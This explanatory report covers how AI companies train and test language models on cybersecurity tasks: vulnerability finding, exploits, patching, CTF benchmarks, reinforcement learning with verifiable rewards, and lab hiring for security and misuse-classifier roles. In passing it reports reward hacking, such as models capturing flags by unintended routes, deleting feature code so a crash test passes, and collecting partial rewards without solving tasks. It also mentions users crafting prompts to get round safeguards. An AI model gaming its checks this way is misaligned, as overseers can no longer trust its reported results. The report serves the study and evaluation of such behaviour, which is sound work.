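# Training AI models on cybersecurity: specialist hiring, reinforcement learning and dual-use risk

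## Software flaws, hacking tests and how models learn from reward

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies now have large language models that can search software for security flaws, fix them, and write programs that exploit them. To train and test these models, the companies employ security specialists, who know what a real attack or a sound repair looks like, and researchers in reinforcement learning. In this training method, a model practises tasks and the score on each attempt shapes its later behaviour. Governments, software makers and independent researchers disagree about whether companies should train these skills on purpose, who should be allowed to use them, and who should decide.

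Much of the disagreement arises because a defender has to do much of what an attacker would do to show that a flaw is real. Both have to locate the flaw, build an input that reaches it, and often continue until the program does something it should not. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer planning to fix a program or from someone preparing to break into one. A good answer looks the same in either case.

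### The life of a flaw

In an invented example, a small software library opens photographs for several hundred other programs, including a web browser and a hospital's image archive. Each photograph can carry a caption, and the file records the caption's length. The library sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as the file specifies. The programmer never wrote a check that the caption fits. Real captions are short, so nobody notices the missing check for eleven years.

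The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not want. The official definitions that NIST, the US standards agency, collects also cover flaws in an organisation's procedures. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the library's makers do not know about it.

The traditional way to find a software flaw is fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Fuzzing would probably catch the caption flaw, but it can miss subtler ones. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that appears only when a single video frame contains tens of thousands of separate pieces. Real video uses a handful. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model of April 2026 that the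 company's researchers were testing, found the flaw after every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it.

A researcher who suspects a flaw in the caption code will often be wrong, so she tests it by making a photograph with a far too long caption and opening it. If she is right, the extra bytes overwrite whatever lies next in memory. The program may then crash, or it may carry on with damaged memory and show no sign of it. Testers therefore run it with a sanitizer, a tool that reports the type and location of memory errors as a program runs. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, which the makers of Chrome and Firefox use, typically doubles a program's running time, stops at the first error and prints the line of code responsible. False alarms are rare. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 flaws that an earlier model had found in Firefox, all 112 were real.

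That reliability extends only to memory errors. If a login page accepts an empty password, no memory error occurs and a sanitizer reports nothing, so recognizing the flaw requires someone who knows what the page was meant to do. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work on such logic flaws, and they give ease of checking as one reason their published cases are mostly memory flaws.

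The photograph that crashes the library is a proof-of-concept. An exploit is a working input or program that goes further, using the vulnerability to achieve an effect such as control of a machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof-of-concept shows only that someone can reach the bug, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. To do harm, an attacker has to control what the stray bytes overwrite. Modern systems make this harder by shuffling the layout of memory to hide where things are, and getting around that often takes a second flaw that leaks addresses. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, divides exploit development into 16 capabilities that a program can check one at a time. It uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.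 Every model that Cheng and colleagues compared could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview managed to run arbitrary code on 21 of them. Only one other model on the public scoreboard did this, on two flaws.

A defender would turn a flaw into a working exploit mostly to learn which repairs are urgent. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, of a kind that compilers normally guard against. Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged it unusable from the source code alone. The model's exploit worked, which showed that the guard was missing at that spot and that anyone on the internet could take full control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service.

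Next the researcher reports the caption flaw to the library's makers, attaching the photograph that causes the crash, and says nothing in public while they work on it. This is called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic sets itself a limit of 90 days plus 45 before it publishes details. The slow part is the work done by people, including the outside professionals Anthropic pays to check serious reports before they go to the software's maintainers, who are often small teams. In April 2026, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were fully patched.

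A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. For the photo library, it is a line or two that rejects long captions. Reopening the photograph that caused the crash is an obvious but weak test of the patch. If a second routine copies the same caption when it makes thumbnails, the photograph may stop crashing the viewer even though the flaw remains. *PatchBench* (2026) raises this objection to SEC-bench, an earlier set of 300 repair tasks, of which OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3%. A patch can also stop the tested crash but break something that used to work. In addition, the flaws in SEC-bench are public, so the model may have reproduced the developers' own patches from memory.

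Users then have to install the patch, which protects only the machines that have it. The browser updates itself within days, but the hospital archive may take two years. During that time the flaw is an N-day, meaning it is known but not yet patched everywhere, and N-days account for a large share of real-world harm. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug", because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which check was missing. The faster someone turns that comparison into an exploit, the less time the hospital has to install the patch.

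### Four skills

| Skill | What it produces | How a test can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A report of an unknown flaw, usually with an input that triggers it | A sanitizer reports a memory error; for a logic flaw, a person judges |
| Exploiting | A working exploit | The exploit retrieves a secret that should be out of reach |
| Fixing | A patch | The crash stops and the program's ordinary functions still work |
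| Detecting and responding | An alert, an account of the intrusion, a cleaned-up system | Detection rules pick out attacks in recorded activity |

A model can be strong at one hacking skill and weak at another, so calling it "good at hacking" means little without specifying the skill and the target. Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic offered in early 2026, found serious flaws almost everywhere the company's researchers looked, but it turned the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same exercise, which left out some of the browser's outer defences. A year earlier, *BountyBench* (2025) tested agents on 25 real systems and found nearly the reverse pattern. The agents were good at exploiting and patching flaws but had difficulty finding unknown ones. The targets probably explain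 part of the difference. The *BountyBench* flaws span the common risks of web applications, where an exploit can be short, whereas a browser engine sits behind several layers of protection.

Detecting and responding is the least measured of the four. It covers sorting alerts, reading logs, working out what an intruder did and removing them. The research group Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, focused explicitly on defence. It has a model read reports about attackers' methods and write rules to detect those methods.

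### Capture the flag and cyber ranges

Many published scores come from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable server, and the player solves the challenge by connecting to the server and retrieving the flag. A computer can grade the answer by comparing it with the flag, so testers of AI models adopted the format early.

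Capture-the-flag exercises leave out much of what a real attack involves. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about tests at the British government institute that evaluates AI models, Ghanem (2025) points out that the server nearly always runs Linux and that the network is at best a handful of machines that can all see one another. There is no monitoring for intruders. The exercise ends at the flag, so it doesn't test whether the player could have carried data out or caused physical effects, and solutions to public challenges circulate online. Players can also reach the flag in ways the designers didn't intend. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks that start from an input that triggers a known flaw and require a working exploit. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw.

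CTFs also became easy for AI models very fast. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models scored 27% on its CTF challenges in August 2025 and 76% that November. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the research organisation RAND revisited challenges that people with a chatbot and eight hours had found very hard in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

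A cyber range is a simulated network for practising and measuring a multi-step attack or defence. "The Last Ones", which features in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, the best models of 2026, nearly complete the range, so this test too has little room left to measure progress.

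These ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. They have no human defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. So when Mythos Preview finished a range, AISI drew the limited conclusion that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had gained access. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, though they admit that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

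### How a model becomes an agent and learns from reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment in an enormous body of writing and code. On its own, the model continues whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the other program executes it in a terminal or debugger and returns the output as new text, and the model writes the next command.

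In Anthropic's searches for zero-days, a program starts a sealed-off computing environment containing the target's source code and gives the model a paragraph that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code for a possible flaw, runs the target software to test whether the flaw is real, and repeats until it outputs either a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem or a statement that it found none. Many copies of the model work in parallel on different files. A final copy then reviews the reports and discards those that are technically correct but trivial.

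Reinforcement learning uses attempts like these to train a model. A model might be given the photo library and a hundred attempts to make it crash. The attempts differ because the model chooses each fragment of text partly at random. If six of them produce a file that sets off the sanitizer, an automatic check scores those six as successes and the rest as failures. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the choices made in the six become more likely. Over thousands of tasks, certain habits, such as looking for lengths that no code checks, become more common because they tended to come before a reward, so nobody has to write down how to find a flaw.

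An RL environment consists of a task, the computer setting for it and the check that scores the result. A score from an objective check is called a verifiable reward. Security offers many such checks, because a sanitizer report or a matching flag is hard to dispute. Training reinforces whatever earned the score, including methods the designers did not intend, a problem known as reward hacking. How often this happens depends on the training algorithm and the design of the reward.

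### What dual-use means

Knowledge or skill is dual-use when it serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. European export law uses a narrower meaning, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, summarises as items with both civil and military purposes. The broader sense fits software better because it covers non-military harm, such as a gang extorting money from a hospital. The things people made during the life of the caption flaw show that dual use is a matter of degree.

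Patching is among the most defensive work in cybersecurity. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 has misuse classifiers, separate systems that flag and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sorts security requests by risk for these classifiers, and it counts repairing an already identified flaw as benign. But attackers can use a published patch to learn where the flaw is on every machine that lacks the patch.

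The photograph that crashes the library is harder to classify. The library's developers need it to reproduce the flaw and test their fix. An attacker who obtains it has the same starting point that *ExploitGym* gives its agents. For some software, a crash is harmful in itself. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider repeatedly crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls.

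A full exploit is more useful for attack than for defence, because it works as it stands against anyone who has not patched. But defenders also write exploits every day, to decide which flaws to fix first or to test a client's network with permission. US export rules allow for both uses. The *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) from BIS, the agency that administers those rules, say that exploit code can be used either to exploit a flaw or to prove that it is exploitable, and that a researcher may send such code privately to a foreign software maker without a licence. An earlier US proposal would have covered many proofs-of-concept, but the Commerce Department withdrew it after many objections, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*.

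Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says that legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authorization. A chat request seldom establishes either, so Anthropic offers verified access, with fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, individual researchers can apply for a tier that covers triaging and validating vulnerabilities, but exploit development requires a higher tier open only to organizations. Work on the FreeBSD flaw would have involved both tiers, since it took a working exploit to show how serious the flaw was.

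## What AI laboratories hire security specialists to do

AI companies' job advertisements describe five kinds of security work. Some hires build the RL environments in which models practise, and others measure how dangerous the resulting models are. Separate teams build misuse classifiers, make products for defenders, and protect the laboratory from intruders and spies. These categories overlap, and one OpenAI post, *Principal Software Engineer, Codex Cyber*, covers cyber-specific training, capability tests, safeguards and products.

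### Building RL environments

Anthropic described the work of its Cybersecurity RL (reinforcement learning) team in a job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, that was online in January 2026. The team belongs to Horizons, the group that leads the company's RL work and has contributed to every Claude release. The engineer designs and builds RL environments, runs experiments and evaluations, and delivers the work into "production training runs", which normally means training models that a company intends to release. The salary is $300,000 to $405,000 a year.

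The stated aims are all defensive, and Anthropic never mentions exploits in the text. It wants to "safely advance" its models' abilities in secure coding, vulnerability remediation (repairing flaws) and other areas of defence. Its example applicants include a white hat hacker, who breaks into systems only with permission, and a security engineer who wants to harden systems at scale.

Anthropic prefers people who have done fuzzing or other applied defensive work, or who have played in or built CTF competitions and cyber ranges. It gives no reason, but this experience is well suited to building training tasks. Someone who has built a CTF challenge has already made most of an RL environment, and has probably seen players reach the flag by an unintended route. A fuzzing specialist can produce crashing inputs in bulk, and each crash can become a repair task. But the same skills would be equally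 useful for building offensive tasks. Even a repair environment needs an input that triggers the flaw, to test whether the repair holds. The team's defensive aims therefore do not show whether some of its environments also reward exploitation.

A job advertisement describes work that a company wants done, so it cannot show what went into training a released model. The position may go unfilled, or the team may discard an environment after a trial, and Anthropic does not say which models would use the work. Anthropic has also stated that certain models had no cyber training, so this team's existence in January 2026 does not explain the hacking skills of the model that the company presented in April.

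On 7 September 2026 Anthropic posted a similar job in Zürich, *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026). The job is in the Security team, which protects Anthropic's own AI systems. The posting repeats the earlier sentence about RL environments and production training runs, but incident response and security analysis replace secure coding among the skills to be taught. The engineer also builds agents that investigate findings and act on them, and may have to be on call. Anthropic now requires both machine learning experience and security expertise, whereas the January posting asked for security expertise and "interest or experience" in training safe models.

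Anthropic still had the San Francisco and New York version of the job under Horizons when a job board listed it on 21 July, so the Zürich job may belong to a second group. In either case, a team that handles real intrusions would have good material for teaching detection and response, the skill that public benchmarks measure least.

Google DeepMind is more open about offence. Google's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Autonomous Security, DeepMind* (2026) describes a week that might include training a model on "multi-step exploitation trajectories", records of the successive steps in an exploit, and designing a reward function, the rule that scores an attempt. The researcher also builds benchmarks for both attack and defence. Google's *Research Engineer, Cyber Gemini, DeepMind* (2026), posted in August, describes a job with the narrower aim of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The engineer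 builds RL environments and training recipes to improve Google's Gemini models and CodeMender, its system for finding and repairing flaws. Google had by then released a specialised model, Gemini Flash 3.5 Cyber, which ties the job to a product line more closely than anything in Anthropic's text does, though Google doesn't list what it trained the model on.

Laboratories can also buy training environments. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Bugcrowd offers hundreds of thousands of them, each built from real open-source software. An agent has to locate a bug, trigger it, judge whether an attacker could exploit it and produce a fix, and the environment scores every step. The technology came from Mayhem Security, which two Carnegie Mellon researchers founded in 2012 and Bugcrowd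 later acquired. Bugcrowd says that large language model providers, which it doesn't name, already use the product and that it replaces years of in-house engineering with a few weeks' work. SecurityBrief's *Bugcrowd launches RL environments for AI security training* (2026) says the product is for developers whose models identify, exploit and repair flaws, so at least one supplier treats exploitation as an ordinary part of training. Bugcrowd also helped make ExploitBench, so a laboratory could buy training tasks from a company that helps write the test. Anyone comparing ExploitBench scores would want to know how much the training tasks and the test overlap.

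Security companies have begun to train models themselves. *Cyber superintelligence lab aims to tilt AI edge to defenders* (Villamil, 2026) describes a laboratory at CrowdStrike, a large security company, whose work includes model training and reinforcement learning. CrowdStrike wants to build its threat researchers' practical knowledge into AI systems, and reports that its models detect threats at a 29% higher rate than leading alternatives.

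### Measuring dangerous capability

OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* assesses how much the company's models would help a criminal, which a benchmark score does not measure, and checks whether its safeguards hold up as attackers use more sophisticated techniques. When a model passes a hacking test, the specialist judges whether the result matters outside the test. An attack that works one time in fifty may be little use to a criminal, and a model adds little danger by giving attackers help they can already get elsewhere.

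Anthropic splits this work between groups. Its *Cyber Evaluations Engineer*, a post advertised in September 2026, tests the safeguards on each release and studies the prompts users write to get round them. The Frontier Red Team, a small research group within the company's policy organisation, works on longer-term questions. The sample projects in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* include demonstrations for policymakers and simulated networks where AI defenders compete against AI attackers, which would provide the active opponents that most cyber ranges lack. The post pays $320,000 to $850,000.

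The red team also builds systems that let models find and patch flaws on their own. The team therefore increases what a model can do in practice while measuring it, even if no one on the team changes the model's training. Some of this is unavoidable, because a tester who gives a model poor tools will underestimate its abilities.

### Building misuse classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic advertised for a researcher, at a salary of $280,000 to $340,000, to build misuse classifiers that distinguish legitimate security research from offensive operations. Requests from the two may look identical, which may explain why the company looked for hands-on experience of penetration testing or exploit development. The researcher would also contribute to the risk assessments that inform decisions to release a model. In another job posting, online in June 2025, Anthropic sought a specialist to devise rules of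 thumb for prohibited and dual-use cyber requests, for use in training the classifiers.

Classifiers are one part of a larger system. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* role covers prevention, monitoring, detection and enforcement across the company's products. The researcher has to weigh how much misuse the system catches against how much it slows the model down, makes it less useful or intrudes on users' privacy.

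Anthropic's Safeguards team also hires vulnerability researchers. Its *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards* studies how criminals might use language models to find and exploit flaws at scale. The engineer also does some of the slow, manual work of disclosure by triaging flaws and helping open-source projects fix them.

### Making products for defenders

In January 2026 Anthropic was recruiting a *Software Engineer, Cybersecurity Products* for a new product effort. Engineers in this role talk to customers, build prototypes, and work with research teams to develop new model capabilities for security. By July OpenAI had a similar opening for a *Product Manager, Cyber Defense and Blue Team*, to work on tools that help security staff investigate threats and write and test detection rules. OpenAI suggests judging the work by how much it improves defensive results per hour of analyst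 time. It plans to prove the tools on its own systems first and to feed practitioners' experience back into model research.

OpenAI also sought an executive to build and scale its "cybersecurity business". The advertisement for the role, *GTM Cyber Security Leader* (GTM stands for "go to market"), was online in June 2026. It asked for 15 to 20 years' experience in enterprise sales or go-to-market work and offered $385,000 to $405,000. Direct experience of AI was optional. By November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was pushing the company further into cybersecurity, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

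### Protecting the laboratory

AI companies also hire security specialists because they are targets themselves. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* is hired to build agents that continuously attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, confirm that the flaws they find are exploitable, and check the repairs. Human specialists approve or reject dangerous actions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced an exercise in which researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to test its defences. Anthropic has advertised for engineers to lead its response to incidents, including insider threats.

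The companies recruit a different sort of specialist to counter espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, hired in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing in November that people with false identities had been applying for its jobs.

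The report ties the recruits with intelligence backgrounds to protecting the companies' staff and secrets, rather than to teaching models to hack. Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary whom OpenAI appointed the same month, advises on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, with a focus on US allies.

### Why neither profession is enough alone

Suppose a team trains a model to repair the photo library described earlier, and gives full marks whenever the harmful photograph no longer crashes the library. On a few attempts, the model deletes the code that reads captions, which stops the crash but also removes the feature. A security engineer would reject that patch, but might not foresee its effect on training. An RL researcher would recognise reward hacking and expect the model to take the shortcut more often, until it deletes code whenever a repair looks hard. But the researcher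 may be unable to tell which of a thousand passing patches a maintainer would accept.

The laboratories differ on whether one person needs both kinds of knowledge.

| Post | Security background | Machine learning background | Yearly base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cybersecurity RL, January 2026 | Required | Interest or experience in training safe models | $300,000–$405,000 |
| Google, Autonomous Security | Two years of applying machine learning to security | Two years of research with standard tools | $174,000–$252,000 |
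| Google, Cyber Gemini | Preferred | Five years with large language models | $174,000–$252,000 |
| OpenAI, Red Team Specialist | Depth here, or working knowledge | Depth here, or working knowledge | $198,000–$320,000 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks | "Nice to have" | Demonstrated deep learning experience | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic, Offensive Security Research | Three years or more | Optional | $320,000–$405,000 |

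AI laboratories need both machine learning and security expertise on their teams, but often don't require both from one person. Google calls its autonomous security work "equal parts ML research and security expertise", while OpenAI accepts red team specialists who are strong in one field and know enough of the other to work across both. For its misuse safeguards, OpenAI will hire a machine learning researcher with no security background to work alongside colleagues who model threats. Anthropic's advertisement for a classifier role acknowledges that the combination is rare and tells applicants that they don't need experience evaluating AI models.

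### Motives

The companies tell applicants openly about most of their motives. They mention defence most often. Google wants defenders to find and fix serious flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic, when recruiting research fellows for 2026, asked for help to "accelerate defensive use of AI". OpenAI is equally open about protecting itself, and wants to stay ahead of its models' capabilities as attackers gain access to them. The duties of the red teams and safeguards staff make plain that the companies also want to measure danger and limit misuse. OpenAI's search for a sales leader shows that it wants revenue too.

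The duties listed in job advertisements are better evidence of why laboratories hire security specialists than the statements of purpose, which are written to attract applicants. Specialists may prefer to join a team that promises to protect people. Judging by the duties, revenue is as well documented a motive as defence, at least at OpenAI, where the Codex Cyber job includes both model training and work on customer products. At Anthropic, the commercial influence on training is partly an inference. The Cybersecurity RL advertisement of January 2026 does not mention customers, but the company's product engineers work with its researchers on new security capabilities.

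The importance of each motive is also a matter of inference. Safeguards may serve sales as well as safety, since a company that can distinguish a hospital's security staff from criminals can offer the hospital a stronger model. Laboratories may also want cyber environments for reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic credits the Horizons team with improving its models' autonomy, coding and reasoning, and long security tasks with objective checks could exercise all three. None of the companies gives this reason in its advertisements.

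## How reinforcement learning trains a model on cyber tasks

Anthropic and Google advertise for people to build security training environments but publish little about what happens when a model practises in them. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has published much more. Its October 2026 report on two large language models, *MiMo-V2.6*, gives the training formula, the mix of tasks, the rule for scoring cyber tasks and examples of the company's models cheating. University researchers have run the same kind of training on much smaller models, in one case with a single graphics processor.

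### One training step

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to trigger the flaw in the photo library, working from the source code and a description of the flaw. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward, R, of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

A success means more on a task that the model usually fails than on one it nearly always solves. The training system therefore compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The difference is the attempt's advantage, A:

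A = R − (average R of the group)

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If only one attempt succeeded, its advantage would be about +0.94, and each of the 15 failures would have about −0.06.

The training system then adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to the advantages, which makes the text of the four successes more likely and that of the twelve failures less likely. The adjustment excludes terminal output because the model did not generate it. The next step repeats the process with new tasks and the slightly changed model.

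Researchers call this method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Some versions, including the one in *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this changes the advantages from +0.75 and −0.25 to about +1.73 and −0.58.

The method gives every fragment of a successful attempt the same advantage, so a pointless command gets as much credit as the one that worked. Over many attempts, pointless commands should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects should roughly cancel. Xiaomi also adds rules for obvious mistakes. A malformed tool call gets no credit in a successful attempt and an extra penalty in a failed one.

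The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If all 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The advantages are also 0 if all 16 fail, since every reward then equals the average of 0. The update is proportional to the advantage, so the model doesn't change and the computing time is wasted. Xiaomi discards these groups and draws more tasks to fill the batch.

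Tasks therefore have to suit the model's current ability. If a model succeeds at a task once in fifty tries, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^16, or about 72%. Hard cyber tasks can easily be this difficult for a small model.

Each step of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts and roughly 3 billion fragments of text. Cyber tasks make up 4% of the total, or about 63 tasks and 1,000 attempts per step, while coding makes up 68%. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. Running the attempts accounted for about 44% of Pro's cost, updating the model for about as much, and grading for the rest.

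### Why Xiaomi trains on known flaws

All the cyber tasks Xiaomi describes have the same form as the photo library example. The model receives a real open-source project with a known flaw and has to build an input that triggers the flaw. Xiaomi regards this as a basic offensive skill because exploit development builds on it, though maintainers need it too.

OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, is attractive for training mainly because it supplies so many tasks. It has tens of thousands of flaws that people have confirmed, and Xiaomi says no other security task comes close to that number. The model gets the compiled program as well as the source code, so it can run the program under a debugger and inspect its memory, as a human researcher would.

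Scoring is difficult because large C and C++ programs have dozens of places where a bad input can cause a crash, and a model rewarded for any crash would learn to find the easiest one. The check has to confirm that the model triggered the flaw specified in the task.

CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 such tasks, checks each input by running it on the program before and after the developers' patch. If only the old version crashes, the input counts as correct. Xiaomi found two problems with this comparison. First, the patch may be incomplete. If the photo library's developers fixed the viewer but forgot the thumbnail routine, a photograph that reached the flaw through thumbnails would crash both versions, and a correct answer would count as a failure. Second, developers may change unrelated things between versions. If the new version also dropped an old file format, a photograph that crashed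 that format's reader would count as a success, although it had nothing to do with the caption flaw.

These errors make benchmark scores less accurate. In training, they also push the model away from correct solutions, because a correct attempt counted as a failure gets a negative advantage. Similarly, Xiaomi rejected language models as judges because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

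Xiaomi instead compares each crash with the sanitizer report for the original flaw. An attempt succeeds only if the crash involves the same type of memory error and occurs in the same function of the project's own code. The check is a simple text comparison, so it takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. The task description comes from the same report and names the error type and the function. CyberGym's descriptions are machine-written, and Xiaomi found many of them too vague or wrong.

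The rule is consistent but can give the wrong result, because one flaw may crash a program in different functions depending on the input, and two separate flaws may cause the same type of error in the same function. The task is also narrower than real vulnerability research. The model is given the location where the crash should happen, so the reward doesn't directly train it to find flaws that nobody has reported. It also receives the full reward for causing the crash, which is well short of a working exploit.

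### What the training achieved

| Benchmark | What it tests | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | Not given |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's own cyber tasks | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | Not given |
| SEC Bench Pro | Reproducing complex flaws from bug reports | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Progress through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
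| ExploitGym | Working exploits | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

The new models improved most at causing known crashes, the skill they practised. Flash matches Pro on CyberGym, which tests this skill, even though Pro has more than three times as many parameters. On ExploitGym, Pro scores about three times as high as Flash, and both are well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Practice at causing known crashes probably helps with exploits, but general ability appears to matter more for them. Xiaomi corrected CyberGym's faulty tasks before using it, so its CyberGym scores are not directly comparable with those other developers report.

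The table does not show how much of the improvement came from cyber training. Between the two generations, Xiaomi also added practice on agent tasks, a lot of coding work, and a final stage in which the model learned from several specialised teacher models. The scores were measured after that final stage.

A smaller experiment by Xiaomi better separates the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. It started with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that scored 5.7 on a short version of the company's cyber benchmark. Training the model to imitate MiMo's work on cyber and other subjects raised the score to 31.3, and reinforcement learning on about 1,000 cyber tasks then raised it to 47.0. The test tasks resemble the training tasks, so the gain does not show that the skill carries over to other kinds of security work. The experiment also leaves open whether a larger model needs cyber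 training at all.

### Getting small models to succeed at all

Small models fail most cyber tasks, and reinforcement learning can teach them little until they sometimes succeed. Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model to patch flaws. The larger one, with 31 billion parameters, improved from 45.5% to 57.5% on SEC-bench after 384 training attempts. The smaller one started at 4.8% and had not improved after 3,584 attempts, nearly all of which earned a reward of zero.

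One remedy is to use easier tasks. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) introduces Random-Crypto, a generator that hides a random flag with one of 50 kinds of weak cryptography. It can produce almost unlimited challenges, and the random flags and settings make it hard for a model to memorise the answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, giving it 1.0 points for the correct flag, 0.2 for a valid request to run code, 0.5 if the code ran without error, and 0.1 for an answer in the right format.

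A model can earn a total of 0.8 from those smaller rewards without solving the challenge. In early experiments with harder challenges, the model rarely found a flag and collected the smaller rewards instead. The researchers then used only easy challenges and deducted points when the model invented a program's output or guessed a flag before doing any work.

With easy challenges, the model learned to run code properly and format its answers within about 50 steps, while the share of attempts that found the flag rose slowly from 10% to 30% over the whole run of about 250 steps. After training without hints, the model solved 88% of the easy test challenges at least once in eight tries. Muzsai and colleagues give two starting figures, 35% and 10%. The 10% figure appears to come from a test that included harder challenges, so 35% is probably the fairer baseline. The trained model was still unreliable,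 solving only 24% of the challenges in at least five of its eight tries. On picoCTF, a public collection of more varied challenges, training added one percentage point without hints and 11 with them.

A model can also learn from experts' work before it practises. For *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) split more than 500 written walkthroughs of hacking exercises into 14,000 steps. They first rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for choosing the same next command as the expert, with partial credit for a similar one. The model then practised on live CTF challenges. It earned 1 point for finding the flag and 0.1 for each command that ran, and lost points for each command that failed.

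The two stages worked much better together than separately. On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 hacking exercises, either stage alone raised the success rate from 3.0% (one task) to 9.1%, while both together raised it to 24.2% (eight tasks). On Cybench, which has 40 harder challenges, both stages together raised it from 7.5% (three tasks) to 15.0% (six tasks). The tests are small, and a task counted as solved if any of three tries worked. Ordinary imitation training on the walkthroughs did not change either success rate.

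Alam and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to threat intelligence, the work of turning reports about flaws and attackers into standard records that security tools can use. In one of their 16 tasks, the model reads a description of a flaw and assigns it one of 944 types from an official catalogue. A program can check the answer exactly, but a small model may not find the right type in any of eight tries.

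For most such questions, the researchers show the correct answer to a slowly updated copy of the model and ask it to explain the reasoning. They discard explanations that are weak or reveal that the answer was supplied, then train the model on the rest, paired with the original question. Across four small models and 12 tests, the average score rose by 15.8 percentage points. The explanations account for 4.3 of those points and plain GRPO for the rest. The explanations clearly helped in 28 of 48 comparisons and clearly hurt in seven. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to keep partly by its score on questions that recur in five of the 12 tests, which may slightly inflate the results.

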